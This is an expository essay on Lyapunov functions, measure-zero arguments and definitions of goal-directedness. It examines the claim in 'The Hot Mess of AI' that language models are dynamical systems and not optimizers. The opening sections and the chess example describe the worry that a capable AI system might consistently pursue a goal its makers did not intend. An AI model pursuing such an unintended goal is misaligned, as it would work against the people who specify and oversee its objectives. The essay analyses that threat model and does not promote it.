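# Control-theoretic conditions for a high-dimensional dynamical system to behave as a goal-directed optimizer

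## What is the claim about language models and optimizers?

A dynamical system is anything whose next state follows from its present one by a fixed rule, perhaps with some randomness, such as a pendulum, a fish population, or a program that reads its own last output before writing the next. An optimizer is a system that keeps moving toward a goal, usually the lowest value of some function. Every optimizer that works step by step is a dynamical system, but many dynamical systems are not optimizers. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hot Mess of AI* that large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents, are "natively dynamical systems, not optimizers". They say developers have to train these models to act as optimizers, just as they have to train them to follow human intent.

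The claim bears on a common worry that a very capable AI system will pursue a goal its makers did not intend. For that to happen, the system must have the wrong goal and pursue it consistently for a long time. Hägele's group, which includes Jascha Sohl-Dickstein of the AI company Anthropic, doubts that such a system would be that consistent. The group published a paper and a shorter blog post, both mostly about experiments measuring how much a model's errors vary from run to run. Each text spends only a paragraph or two on the mathematical argument, which is meant to explain why anyone should expect inconsistency.

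The wording differs a little between versions. In the paper, Hägele and colleagues restrict the statement to models "prior to reinforcement learning", the stage of training that rewards a model for good outcomes. The blog post has no such restriction. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, preserves the post's first version, which also lacked the word "natively". The qualifiers matter because developers now put nearly all leading models through reinforcement learning. Read strictly, the claim describes models before that stage and leaves open whether they are optimizers after it.

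### The two mathematical statements

In the blog post, Hägele and colleagues write that the "number of constraints required for monotonic progress toward a goal" often "grows exponentially with the dimensionality of the state space", a sentence the revision left unchanged. Monotonic progress is progress with no backward steps. Dimensionality is the number of independent quantities needed to describe the system at one moment. If each extra quantity doubled the number of constraints, a system with ten quantities would need about a thousand constraints and one with a hundred about 10^30. The post does not specify what counts as one constraint, and "often" allows for exceptions.

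In the paper, Hägele and colleagues instead write that the dynamical systems "that act as optimizers of a fixed loss" form a set that "is measure zero in the space of all dynamical systems". A loss is a function that scores how bad an outcome is, so an optimizer of a fixed loss always works to lower the same score. Measure zero means roughly that the set takes up no share of the space. They add that a model's effective state and action space expands as the model gains capabilities, and that this makes the difficulty worse.

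That addition does not follow from the measure-zero statement, because a share of zero cannot shrink as the space grows. A count like the one in the blog post could get worse with size. Either statement could therefore be true without the other, so the two need separate tests.

Neither text derives either statement or cites a theorem for it. In the paper, Hägele and colleagues write that they do not explore, by experiment or theory, the mechanisms behind the growing inconsistency they measured. They offer the remarks on dynamical systems as "motivating observations", alongside the remark that random variation tends to accumulate over a run unless something corrects it. That label seems fair. Both statements may well be true under some interpretation, but anyone who wants to base a conclusion on them has to specify that interpretation and prove the statements under it.

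Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the underlying idea, a "hot mess theory of intelligence" in which more intelligent agents behave less coherently, and supported it with a small survey in which fellow scientists ranked animals, people, organizations and AI models. Part of the argument, concerning control, was that acting only in pursuit of one well-defined goal is "an extremely strong constraint" on a system's behavior, and that it should become harder to satisfy as the system grows more intelligent and therefore more complex. The 2026 texts added the exponential and the measure.

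### A marble in a bowl

A marble rolling with friction in a long trough is enough to introduce the vocabulary. We assume the marble rolls only left and right across the trough, so that we need few numbers to describe its motion.

The marble's state is its position x, measured from the lowest point, together with its velocity v. Velocity is included because a marble at the bottom may be still or moving, and this affects what happens next. The state space is the set of all pairs (x, v), which can be drawn as a two-dimensional plane. In a round bowl, the marble has two position coordinates and two velocity components, so the state space has four dimensions. Ten marbles in ten round bowls make a system with forty dimensions.

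One way to write the rule of motion is as a pair of equations:

dx/dt = v

dv/dt = −kx − cv

The steepness of the trough is k, and the friction is c. The equations assign each point of the plane an arrow with components v and −kx − cv, which shows where the state is heading and how fast. Together, these arrows form a vector field. If k = 1 and c = 0.5, and the marble is released from rest at x = 1, the arrow at that point is (0, −1). The marble's position is not changing yet, but it is accelerating toward the bottom.

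The other way is to look at the marble only at the ticks of a clock, say ten per unit of time. The rule is then an iterated map, a function that turns the present state into the next one and is applied again to each result. The new position is approximately x + 0.1v, and the new velocity is approximately v − 0.1(x + 0.5v). From (1, 0) the marble goes to (1, −0.1), then (0.99, −0.195), then about (0.97, −0.284). A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so this description fits it better than the first.

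The sequence of states is a trajectory. For this marble, it is a spiral in the plane of position and velocity that winds inward as the swings get smaller, approaching the point (0, 0), where the marble lies still at the bottom. That point is an equilibrium, a state the system stays in unless disturbed. If the trough has a rounded rim, a marble balanced exactly on top of the rim is also at equilibrium, but a slight disturbance would make it roll off.

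The bottom is different because nearby trajectories approach it and stay near it, which makes it an attractor. The Exploratorium's *The State Space* sorts attractors into fixed points, limit cycles and chaotic attractors, which correspond to equilibrium, oscillation and unpredictable behavior. A pendulum clock has a limit cycle, so after a push it returns to its regular swing instead of coming to rest. A system may also have no attractor. Without friction (c = 0), the marble swings forever as widely as it began, and although the bottom is still an equilibrium, no other trajectory settles there.

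The basin of attraction is the set of starting states that end up at a given attractor. For a marble in a bowl, the basin is a region of positions and velocities taken together, because a marble that starts near the bottom with enough speed will go over the rim. *The ground of optimization*, an essay that describes optimization in terms of basins, states that every such basin has a finite extent. The two equations above describe an ideal trough that, unlike a real one, has no rim, so its basin is the entire plane.

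The remaining term is feedback, which VOER's *Introduction to Systems* defines as an arrangement in which a system's output also contributes to its input. The wall of the trough provides feedback because the marble's position determines the slope under it, the slope determines the push, and the push changes the position. A flat tray provides no such feedback, so the marble stops wherever friction halts it. But a person can give it an attractor again by watching the marble and repeatedly tilting the tray to send it back toward the center. Much of control theory is about designing these corrections.

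The marble also shows that whether progress is monotonic depends on how it is measured. Released at x = 1, the marble rolls down, overshoots the bottom and climbs the far side, so its distance from the bottom alternately falls and rises. Its total energy, kinetic plus potential, never rises, because friction only removes energy. For a complicated system, it may be far from obvious which measure to try.

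Some systems may have no such yardstick. In a footnote to the 2023 essay, Sohl-Dickstein states that biological evolution has no Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every trajectory until the system reaches its target. The example is runaway sexual selection, in which a trait such as the peacock's tail can spread because it helps its bearers against their rivals, even though it lowers the fitness of the species as a whole. Another footnote makes a similar point about reinforcement learning, where algorithms usually learn from out-of-date data and through several models that influence one another. Training therefore resembles a "non-conservative" system, one whose directions of motion do not all point down a single landscape, more than the optimization of any fixed objective.

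### What "measure zero" means

Suppose a straight line crosses a square sheet of paper parallel to one edge, and the sheet has sides of length 1. A point is picked from the sheet at random, with equal areas equally likely. A strip of width 0.01 that covers the line has area 0.01, so the chance of hitting the line is no more than one in a hundred. A strip of width 0.001 lowers that limit to one in a thousand. Because the strip can be made as thin as we like, the line's area is smaller than every positive number. It is therefore zero, which is what it means for the line to have measure zero in the plane.

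A line on a page has measure zero, but it contains infinitely many points, and anyone can put a pencil tip on one of them. Measure zero means that a random pick has zero probability of landing in the set. The set can still be possible, and even easy, to reach deliberately.

The same reasoning applies to systems. If the friction c can take any value between 0 and 1, then c = 0 is a single point in that range, so frictionless marbles have measure zero among all marbles. A property usually has measure zero if it requires an exact equation, such as c = 0, but not if it requires only an inequality, such as c > 0. The significance of the statement about optimizers depends largely on which kind of property "acting as an optimizer" is.

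The space of all dynamical systems has no agreed measure, the equivalent of area on a sheet of paper. Each point in the space is a whole rule of motion, which generally takes infinitely many numbers to specify. *Prevalence*, a mathematical paper on the phrase "almost every", lists properties that sets of measure zero should keep in such spaces. One is that a set of measure zero still has measure zero after it is shifted. The Wiener measure, which suits some problems about continuous functions, lacks this property. Hägele and colleagues do not name a measure, so their statement can't be checked without a further definition.

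The intuition behind the claim has some parallel in mathematics. *Complexities of differentiable dynamical systems* (2019) calls a property "typical" if it holds for all systems outside a negligible set, and reports that typical behavior is much more complex than expected, for instance in how fast the number of periodic points grows. However, complex behavior is not the same as failure to pursue a goal.

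### Three questions inside one word

Hägele and colleagues say it is "very hard" to constrain a generic dynamical system to act as an optimizer, or "extremely difficult" in the blog post. This claim involves at least three questions, and the marble example shows that their answers can differ.

The difficulty of proving that a system makes progress depends heavily on the method and on how much structure the system has. Suppose someone checks the marble by trial, with ten starting values for each coordinate. The trough takes 100 releases, the round bowl takes 10,000, and the ten round bowls together, with their forty coordinates, take 10^40. This exponential growth with dimension may be what the sentence in the blog post refers to. Yet the energy argument covers all forty coordinates in one line, because friction drains energy from each marble and therefore from the whole set. The difficulty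 of the proof has no effect on whether the marbles roll to the bottom.

A system can be guaranteed to reach its goal and still be too slow to be useful. Filling the trough with honey slows the marble, but the same energy argument still guarantees that it settles at the bottom. With k = 1 and c = 0.5, the marble's swings shrink by half about every 2.8 units of time. With c = 100, the marble takes about 69 units to halve its distance from the bottom.

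The measure-zero statement concerns only how rare it is for a system to make progress at all, not the other two questions. For example, a rule that exactly follows the steepest slope of a round bowl belongs to a set of measure zero, yet it makes progress quickly and is very easy to verify. Rarity matters most when systems are drawn at random, which is not how developers train a language model. Rarity also depends on how strictly "optimizer" is defined, because exact descent on one fixed loss is a much narrower requirement than reaching the target by any route.

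## When does a system count as pursuing a goal?

Since the 1940s, engineers, philosophers and AI safety researchers have proposed definitions of goal-seeking that are looser than exact descent on a single loss function. A system can easily satisfy one of these definitions but not another.

### Three definitions

The oldest answer comes from cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) wanted to keep the word "purpose" without implying that a future goal can cause present behavior. They called behavior purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at some final condition, and they held that it requires negative feedback, in which the system responds to the gap between its present state and the goal in a way that tends to close it. A torpedo that homes in on a ship has a purpose in this sense,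 but a clock does not, because its orderly motion has no final condition to reach.

A system that uses feedback can still fail to reach its goal. Suppose a machine measures its error at each step and applies a correction in proportion. If the correction is half the error, an error of 8 shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. If the correction is two and a half times the error, 8 becomes −12, then 18, then −27. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine of this kind, which chases a moving light and swings wider with every overshoot. They compare it to patients with disease of the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. Because Rosenblueth and colleagues define goal pursuit by its mechanism, a system can meet their definition without reaching its goal.

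Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that moves from a broad basin of starting states toward a small set of target states, and continues to do so when something disturbs it. The system includes both whatever does the optimizing and whatever it acts on, such as builders and the house they are building. A satellite does not qualify because it stays in its new orbit after a push, nor does a capped bottle of water, because the water only stays where it already was.

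One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts from a guess x and repeatedly takes a small step down the slope of (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the guess while the program runs, the next steps correct for it and the answer comes out the same, whereas most software would crash or give a wrong result. Flint says the basin includes every number the computer can represent, which is too generous. With the essay's step size of 0.001, guesses between 0 and about 15.8 lead to √2, but a guess of −1 leads to −√2 and a guess of 30 diverges.

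*The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (Heylighen, 2022) begins with the signs earlier writers used to recognize goals, including persistence, negative feedback and "equifinality", which means that many different starting points lead to the same end. Heylighen argues that all these signs follow if a goal is an attractor, because a system that stays within the attractor's basin automatically compensates for disturbances. The definition also requires the attractor to be "far from equilibrium", and this is the most disputed requirement.

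### Four tests and four systems

These definitions, together with the "monotonic progress" in the blog post by Hägele and colleagues, contain four different tests:

- Steady progress: a fixed quantity improves at every step.
- Many starts: the system reaches the target from a wide range of states.
- Recovery: after a disturbance, the system heads for the same target again.
- Retargeting: a small change gives the system a new target and leaves the machinery as it was.

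None of the three definitions requires steady progress. Retargeting comes from Flint, who uses it to describe optimizing systems but does not require it. The many-starts and recovery tests are nearly the same if a disturbance only moves the system to another state, since the system then recovers whenever the new state lies in the basin. They differ when the disturbance changes the rule of motion, for example by putting a wall across the valley. Flint points out that a wall stops a rolling ball, but a capable robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom would lift it over.

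| System | Steady progress | Many starts | Recovery | Retargeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | In energy, but not in distance | Yes, within the rim | From pushes, but not from walls | No |
| Thermostat | Only until the room is warm | Yes, in cold weather | Yes | Yes, with the dial |
| Route planner | In remaining route, but not in straight-line distance | Yes, wherever roads connect | Yes, including from closed roads | Yes, with a new address |
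| Chess program | Not in any known quantity for the whole game | Depends on the opponent | Yes, from most replies | Yes, if the scoring is separate |

The marble meets every condition except retargeting, because no tiny change to the marble or the bowl will make it settle somewhere else. That would require moving or reshaping the bowl.

Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and its heater switches on below 19 and off above 21. A room that starts at 12 degrees warms steadily until the heater switches off. It then cools from 21 to 19, moving away from 20 during the second half of that drop. The thermostat therefore fails the steady progress test if its target is exactly 20 degrees, but passes if the target is the whole band from 19 to 21. Goals that consist of staying within limits need their own mathematics. The basin is also limited, since a heater cannot cool a room that is at 30 degrees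 in summer.

We treat the route planner, the car and an obedient driver as one system, which has to reach a house across a river. The house is 2 km to the east, and the nearest bridge is 3 km to the west. The car drives west, crosses, and then drives 5 km east. At the bridge, its straight-line distance from the house has grown from 2 km to 5 km, but the remaining route has fallen from 8 km to 5 km (ignoring the width of the river), and it keeps falling until the car arrives. If the bridge is closed and the next one is 4 km further west, the remaining route jumps to 13 km and then starts falling again. Like a kick that adds energy to the marble, that jump does not count against the system.

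Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, considers a detour of this kind a hallmark of intelligent behavior. Watson treats a system that only moves downhill on its landscape as ordinary, and reserves "goal-directed" for systems that accept a short-term loss for a long-term gain. By that standard, steady progress in an obvious quantity is, if anything, evidence against a goal. The planner does steadily reduce the length of the remaining route, but calculating that length requires having already solved the routing problem.

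In chess, it is harder to find a quantity that consistently tracks progress toward winning. A program may give up its queen to force checkmate three moves later, so the value of its pieces can fall as it gets closer to winning. For endings with few pieces, programmers have computed tables of how many moves remain before a forced checkmate, and a winning program that follows the table lowers this number with every move. Nobody has such a table for the whole game, so the program relies on an estimated score, which can drop when the opponent finds a strong reply. Whether the program wins from many starts depends on its opponent. The program is easy to retarget if it uses separate code to search through possible moves and to score the results, because reversing the sign of the score makes it try to lose without changing the search.

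### The marble objection

A marble passes three of the tests, though few people would say it is pursuing anything. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem and considers six extra conditions that might exclude marbles and pendulums, several based on the philosopher Ernest Nagel's work. One requires at least two independent forces that restore the goal state. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath, so that gravity and magnetism both pull it back. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated excludes this pendulum. But it also excludes a clear case of goal-directedness, the system that keeps mammals' blood at about 90% water, because the kidneys and muscles each respond to the blood separately.

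Bedau concludes that no condition on a system's dynamics is enough to make it goal-directed. Goal-directedness also requires value, meaning that the system's behavior has to be good for someone or something. A marble in a bowl would become part of a goal-directed system if it served as an animal's organ of balance, even though it would roll in exactly the same way.

Heylighen tries to solve the problem with physics, by counting only attractors far from equilibrium. "Equilibrium" here is thermodynamic, meaning a state that lasts without any supply of energy. Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021), in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, contrast a ball at rest at the bottom of a pit with a state that takes a continuing supply of energy to reach and maintain. A warm room in winter is a state of the second kind, so the thermostat still counts as goal-directed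 and the marble does not. Rosenblueth and colleagues made a similar restriction in their 1943 paper by looking for purpose only in "active" behavior, where the object itself is the source of the energy it puts out. This also excludes a rolling marble. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014) justifies the restriction differently, on the grounds that the only desire anyone could ascribe to an equilibrium system is to stay as it is, and this predicts very little.

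The restriction still lets in systems that few people would call goal-directed. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, object that returning to an attractor is too weak a condition for agency, since a flame and a hurricane can also show stable behavior. Both depend on a constant flow of energy, so the restriction does not exclude them. Nor does it exclude one of Bedau's pendulums, which hangs in a gravity-free chamber over an electromagnet powered by a waterfall.

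The opposite complaint, that the restriction excludes too much, comes from a study of Lenia. Lenia is a computer simulation in which each cell of a grid holds a number between 0 and 1 and updates it according to the numbers around it. Under some update rules, compact patterns called creatures hold their shape and glide across the grid. In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) blanked out parts of the grid so that no information could come from them. They released four kinds of creature in ten such environments, facing in each of 360 directions. Three kinds tended to turn away from the blank regions, although the rules were not written to produce avoidance. The fourth died when it ran into them.

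The group also placed a small blank patch at every point of each creature's body. In many positions the creature regained its shape, sometimes with a new heading. Large turns happened only after long recoveries that badly distorted the shape. If the target is the creature's own shape, Lenia creatures do well on recovery and on reaching the target from many starts. They do not make steady progress toward it, because they may move further from their normal shape before they return.

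Cool and colleagues point out that Lenia satisfies many of the classic criteria for goal-directedness but has no obvious energy variable, so Heylighen's restriction excludes it. This is an argument about a definition, and their experiments do not test it. Counting the electricity used by the computer running Lenia would let Lenia qualify, but it would also readmit a simulated marble in a bowl. For software, the energy condition seems to exclude everything or nothing, depending on whether the hardware counts as part of the system, so it is little help with chess programs or language models.

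Retargeting separates the marble from the other three systems without referring to energy, but it would be a poor definition of a goal because living things often fail this test. Flint notes that making a tree grow leaves of a different shape would require changing the genetic code in all its cells at once. Flint and Cool's group both prefer a sliding scale, with the marble at the low end. A scale seems right for questions about guaranteed progress. Although the marble is a problem for theories of what purpose is, a proof that a system will reach its target works the same way whether or not the target counts as a goal.

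### Some function, or a function named in advance

The route planner passed the steady progress test only after the measure of progress was changed from straight-line distance to remaining route distance. Allowing such changes after the fact makes the test very easy to pass. For any system that reliably settles at a target, let T be the time left until it comes within a millimeter of the target and stays there. T falls by one second every second until it reaches zero, so the system passes. A more useful version of this result is the theorem that a stable system always descends some function, called a Lyapunov function.

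Even a system with no target can pass. A clock that also shows the full date never returns to an earlier reading, so "minus the date" falls every day. Billiard balls, which Flint excludes because a nudge changes where they come to rest, can pass if the target is "all balls at rest". They reach that target from every start and after every nudge, and their total kinetic energy never rises on the way. *Defining optimization*, a page from a research group seeking a formal definition, lists "trivial optimization" among the difficult cases. Tugby, a philosopher at Durham University, finds a related difficulty in definitions based on what a system would do in other circumstances, which are hard to keep free of counterexamples and circularity without making them trivial.

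The test for goal pursuit is much harder to pass if someone chooses a function f before looking at the system and then checks whether the system lowers it. The billiard balls lower their kinetic energy, but they do not lower the distance between the red ball and the corner pocket. The observer must also fix the system's boundary beforehand, because *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) argues that the same physical system may or may not show goal-directed behavior depending on what the observer defines as the agent.

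Suppose a chess program collects as many queens as it can instead of giving checkmate. It fails to optimize for winning, the objective its makers specified, but it consistently optimizes for the number of queens it has. The worry about AI systems with unintended goals is that they will consistently optimize for the wrong objective in this way. A developer who wants a useful system needs it to optimize for the specified objective.

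The "fixed loss" in the measure-zero claim by Hägele and colleagues could mean either a loss named in advance or any loss that stays the same over time. Let D(f) be the set of systems that always lower a loss f. On the first reading, the claim is about D(f) for one particular f. On the second, it is about the union of D(f) over all f, which can be large even if each D(f) has measure zero, just as horizontal lines of measure zero together cover a sheet of paper.

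## What does a Lyapunov function guarantee, and which systems have one?

The energy argument shows where the marble will end up without tracing its path. In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov generalized this kind of argument into a technique called the direct method. Kellett (2015), in the survey *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method*, calls it arguably the most widely used technique for analyzing stability. It is appealing because it doesn't require solving the equations of motion, but finding a suitable function is hard.

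### The direct method

Let z stand for the whole state of a system and F(z) for the arrow at that state, so that the rule of motion is dz/dt = F(z). Suppose z* is an equilibrium. A Lyapunov function V gives every state near z* a number, which is zero at z*, positive everywhere else, and never rises along a trajectory. The rate at which V changes is

dV/dt = ∇V(z) · F(z)

Here ∇V is the gradient of V, which points in the direction in which V rises fastest. The dot means multiplying the two vectors component by component and adding the results. The right-hand side depends only on the present state, so anyone can check its sign without knowing where the trajectory goes next.

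If dV/dt is zero or negative near z*, z* is stable, which means that trajectories stay as close to it as we like if they start close enough. If dV/dt is negative at every nearby state except z*, V is a strict Lyapunov function and z* is asymptotically stable, which means that nearby trajectories also converge to it.

*Metriplectic relaxation to equilibria* (Bressan, Kraus and colleagues, 2025) gives a full proof that the target is stable, but the idea can be seen with two circles around it. V is positive everywhere on the larger circle, so its lowest value there is some number m above zero. Since V is continuous and equals zero at the target, the smaller circle can be chosen so that V is below m everywhere inside it. A trajectory that starts inside the smaller circle can never cross the larger one, because V would have to rise to at least m, and V never increases along a trajectory.

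If V is strict, it keeps falling but cannot go below zero, so it approaches a limit. If that limit were above zero, the trajectory would stay outside some small disc around the target, and so remain in the ring between the disc and the larger circle. Throughout this ring, V falls at a rate of at least some positive number M. If V started at 3, it would be negative after more than 3/M units of time, which is impossible. The limit is therefore zero, and since V is zero only at the target, the trajectory approaches the target.

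The same argument works in any number of dimensions, with spheres in place of circles. To cover all starting states instead of only nearby ones, V must also grow without limit as the state moves away from the target, so that no trajectory can escape to infinity while V falls.

### A spiral in numbers

With k = 1 and c = 0.5, the marble's state (x, v), its position and velocity, spirals in toward (0, 0). The marble's energy is E = ½x² + ½v², and the formula above gives dE/dt = −0.5v². This derivative is never positive, so the bottom is stable. But it is zero whenever v = 0, which happens each time the marble turns around, so the energy is not a strict Lyapunov function.

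A small change produces one that is. Let W = x² + 0.5xv + v². Its gradient is (2x + 0.5v, 0.5x + 2v), and the dot product of this with the arrow (v, −x − 0.5v) is −0.5x² − 0.25xv − 0.5v², which equals −0.5W. So W loses about 39% of its value per unit of time, whatever the marble's position and velocity.

| Time | Position x | Velocity v | Energy E | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
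| 1 | 0.61 | −0.66 | 0.404 | 0.607 |
| 2 | −0.07 | −0.59 | 0.174 | 0.368 |
| 3 | −0.43 | −0.11 | 0.099 | 0.223 |
| 4 | −0.34 | 0.25 | 0.089 | 0.135 |
| 5 | −0.04 | 0.29 | 0.044 | 0.082 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.020 | 0.050 |

The distance from the bottom falls to 0.07, rises to 0.43 and falls again. The energy hardly changes between times 3 and 4 because the marble is turning around, and friction removes little energy when the marble moves slowly.

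LaSalle's principle lets us use the energy without modifying it, because the principle allows for functions that sometimes stop decreasing. It states that a bounded trajectory along which V never rises must approach the largest set of states in which V is not changing and which the system never leaves. For the marble, E is not changing only when v = 0. If v = 0 but x is not zero, the slope sets the marble moving at once. The marble can therefore stay at v = 0 only at (0, 0), so it must approach that state.

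The principle guarantees that a marble on a flat tray with friction will stop, but it doesn't determine where. The marble's kinetic energy also stops decreasing when v = 0, but here the marble can stay at rest anywhere.

### The same test for systems that move in steps

For a map, which takes each state z to a next state G(z), the strict condition is V(G(z)) < V(z) at every nearby state except the target. The proof must also rule out the state jumping over the circle. Continuity of G does this by making the jumps small near an equilibrium.

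A Lyapunov function for a flow can fail for a map that approximates the flow. For example, with the simple update from before and ten clock ticks per unit of time, the marble's first tick takes it from (1, 0) to (1, −0.1), which raises its energy from 0.5 to 0.505. W still falls, by 4% at every tick. With ticks a time h apart, each tick multiplies W by 1 − 0.5h + h². At h = 0.5 this factor is 1, so the computed marble keeps going round without settling at the bottom. With longer ticks it spirals outward.

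Hernández-Solano and Atencia (2022) found similar failures in *Numerical methods that preserve a Lyapunov function for ordinary differential equations*. They ran standard numerical methods on the Duffing equation, which describes an oscillator with a nonlinear spring. Some runs settled into cycles that the true system does not have, and in others the energy did not decrease.

### Progress while the goal gets worse

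Some methods designed for optimization overshoot their target just as the marble does. Plain gradient descent, with small enough steps, lowers its loss at every step. The heavy-ball method, a prototype for the momentum methods that developers use to train neural networks, adds a fraction β of the previous move:

x_next = x − α∇f(x) + β(x − x_previous)

Here f is the loss and α is the step size. With f(x) = ½x², α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, a run that starts from rest at x = 1 has an initial loss of 0.5. After five steps the loss is 0.0004, but the point is moving fast and overshoots the minimum, and after nine steps the loss is back up to 0.18. Throughout, the sum f(x) + 4.5(x − x_previous)² falls by 10% at every step, from 0.5 at the start to 0.295 after five steps and 0.194 after nine.

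The added term is a kinetic energy. In *Non-monotone Behavior of the Heavy Ball Method*, Danilova, Kulakova and Polyak (2018) prove that the sum of the loss and a suitable multiple of the squared last move never rises if α is below 1/L and β² is at most 1 − αL, where L is the greatest curvature of the loss. This holds even if the loss is not bowl-shaped. Outside these limits the swings can be large. For example, with the tuning that is fastest in the long run on quadratic losses, the distance from the minimum can first grow to at least √κ/(2e) times its starting value, where κ is the ratio of the greatest curvature to the smallest. This is a factor of about 18 when κ = 10,000.

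The blog post by Hägele and colleagues uses the phrase "monotonic progress toward a goal". If this means that the loss itself must improve at every step, a standard optimization method doesn't qualify. That seems to be a reason to read the phrase more broadly, as progress in some function connected with the goal.

For a planner, there is a natural candidate for this function. Let J(z) be the optimal cost-to-go, the least total cost of getting from state z to the goal. It satisfies Bellman's equation:

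J(z) = minimum over actions a of [cost(z, a) + J(next state)]

A planner that always picks the action with the smallest bracketed value therefore has J(next state) = J(z) − cost(z, a). If every action has a positive cost, J falls at every step by that action's cost. This is why the remaining route to a house across a river shrinks by a kilometer for every kilometer driven, even while the car heads away from the house. A car that only made moves that reduced its straight-line distance to the house would stop at the riverbank, which would be an equilibrium away from the goal.

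Real planners mostly use estimates of J, which satisfy Bellman's equation only approximately. The guarantee still holds if the estimate falls at every step, but someone has to check that it does.

### Every asymptotically stable equilibrium has a Lyapunov function

Converse theorems start from stability and prove that a Lyapunov function exists. In 1949 José Luis Massera proved this for any asymptotically stable equilibrium of a system whose rule of motion is fixed and smooth enough. In separate 1956 papers, Massera and Jaroslav Kurzweil showed that a continuous rule is enough and that the function can always be infinitely smooth. According to Kellett, Gordon later gave the first such theorems for systems that move in steps.

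Massera's construction is an optimal cost-to-go in a case with no choices to make. Charge the system a penalty at every moment that depends on its distance from the target, and let V(z) be the total it will pay if it starts at z:

V(z) = ∫ α(distance from target at time t) dt, from now to infinity

Here α is a penalty, not a step size, and it has to shrink fast enough near the target to keep the total finite. The total includes only the penalty still to come, so it falls as time passes. For the marble, with the squared length of (x, v) as the penalty, the total is 2.25x² + xv + 2v². When the marble is at rest at x = 1, the total is 2.25 and is falling at a rate of 1.

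This construction is of little use for determining whether a system is stable, because adding up the future penalties requires knowing the future trajectory, which the direct method was meant to avoid. Linear systems are an exception, because their function is always quadratic and can be found with ordinary algebra. Kellett compares the converse theorems to Claude Shannon's channel coding theorem, which proves that good codes exist without providing one.

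The smoothness makes this guarantee robust to small errors in the rule of motion. Away from the target, a strict Lyapunov function V falls with some margin, so V still falls after a small enough change to the rule, except perhaps very close to the target.

### From falling to steepest descent

A system that lowers V need not move in the direction of steepest descent. At (1, 0), the energy of the marble falls fastest in the direction (−1, 0), but the marble's arrow is (0, −1), at right angles to it. McLachlan and two colleagues found a way to write both kinds of motion in one form. In *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems*, McLachlan, Quispel and Robidoux (1998) show that, under mild technical conditions, any system along which V never rises has the form

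dz/dt = L(z)∇V(z)

wherever ∇V is not zero. L(z) is a matrix that never points uphill: for any vector u, the product u · Lu is zero or negative. If V is strict, the product is negative for every u other than zero, and if the system conserves V it is always zero. For the marble and its energy, L has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, −0.5). The 1 and −1 exchange height for speed without changing the energy, and the −0.5 is friction.

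There is an explicit formula for L in any number of dimensions. Writing g for ∇V and I for the identity matrix, it is

L = [Fgᵀ − gFᵀ + (F · g)I] / |g|²

Multiplying L by g cancels everything except F. The first two terms together move the state along a surface on which V is constant, and the last term moves it in the direction in which V decreases fastest. McLachlan and colleagues also prove a version for maps, with a finite difference in place of the gradient.

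A stronger theorem shows that even the sideways motion is part of steepest descent under a suitable metric, the rule for measuring distances and angles at each state. The direction of steepest descent depends on the metric because it is the direction that lowers V most per unit of distance. In *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*, Bárta, Chill and Fašangová (2012) prove that any system with a strict Lyapunov function V has a metric in which it follows the steepest descent of V at every state that is not an equilibrium.

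Bárta repeats the construction in *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*. At each state, the construction splits every possible movement into a part along the system's arrow and a part along the surface where V is constant. It then defines a metric that makes the two parts perpendicular, whatever the ordinary angle between them. At (1, 0), the marble's arrow is (0, −1) and the line of constant W runs in the direction (1, −4), so the new metric has to make a 14-degree angle a right angle. With the energy in place of W, the construction fails because the arrow lies exactly along the line of constant energy, which is why the theorem needs V to be strict.

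The exception for equilibria matters because the target is an equilibrium. Close to an equilibrium, steepest descent in a smooth metric amounts to shrinking along fixed directions without rotation, but the marble rotates all the way in. Bárta proves that for spirals like this one, no such metric extends to the equilibrium, whichever twice-differentiable Lyapunov function we choose.

*Characterisation of gradient flows for a given functional* (Brooks and Maas, 2022) determines when a smooth system with a well-behaved minimum follows steepest descent of a function chosen beforehand, in a metric that includes the equilibrium. The system must lower the function everywhere except at its minimum, where it must come to rest. Near the minimum, its motion must also be free of rotation in the geometry defined by the function's curvature. This last condition can exclude a system that always lowers the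 function. For example, a Markov chain moves at random among a set of states, and its probabilities always change in a way that lowers their relative entropy, a measure of their difference from the long-run probabilities. But Brooks and Maas report that this change is steepest descent of relative entropy, in some metric, only if the chain is reversible, which means that in the long run it moves from any state to any other as often as it moves back.

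### What rules out a strict Lyapunov function

In the region where a Lyapunov function V is strict, there can be no cycles apart from the target, because V would have to be lower when a trajectory returned to a state than when it left, although the state is the same. Nor can the system keep coming back arbitrarily close to a state it has left, because V would have to keep returning almost to its old value, which it cannot do if it only falls.

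Recurrence inside the target does not rule out a strict Lyapunov function. The thermostat's cycle rules one out if the target is exactly 20 degrees, but not if the target is the whole band from 19 to 21 degrees.

In 1978 Charles Conley proved that recurrence is, in a sense, the only obstacle to having a Lyapunov function. *The Fundamental Theorem of Dynamical Systems* (Lewis, 2025) reviews this result and its extensions from flows to maps. Conley used a broad notion of recurrence, in which a state is chain-recurrent if the system can return to it with the help of occasional nudges, no matter how small the nudges are required to be. Equilibria, cycles and all the states of a frictionless marble are chain-recurrent. Outside the chain-recurrent part the system is gradient-like, meaning that a single function, called a complete Lyapunov function, falls along every trajectory there and stays constant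 along trajectories in the chain-recurrent part.

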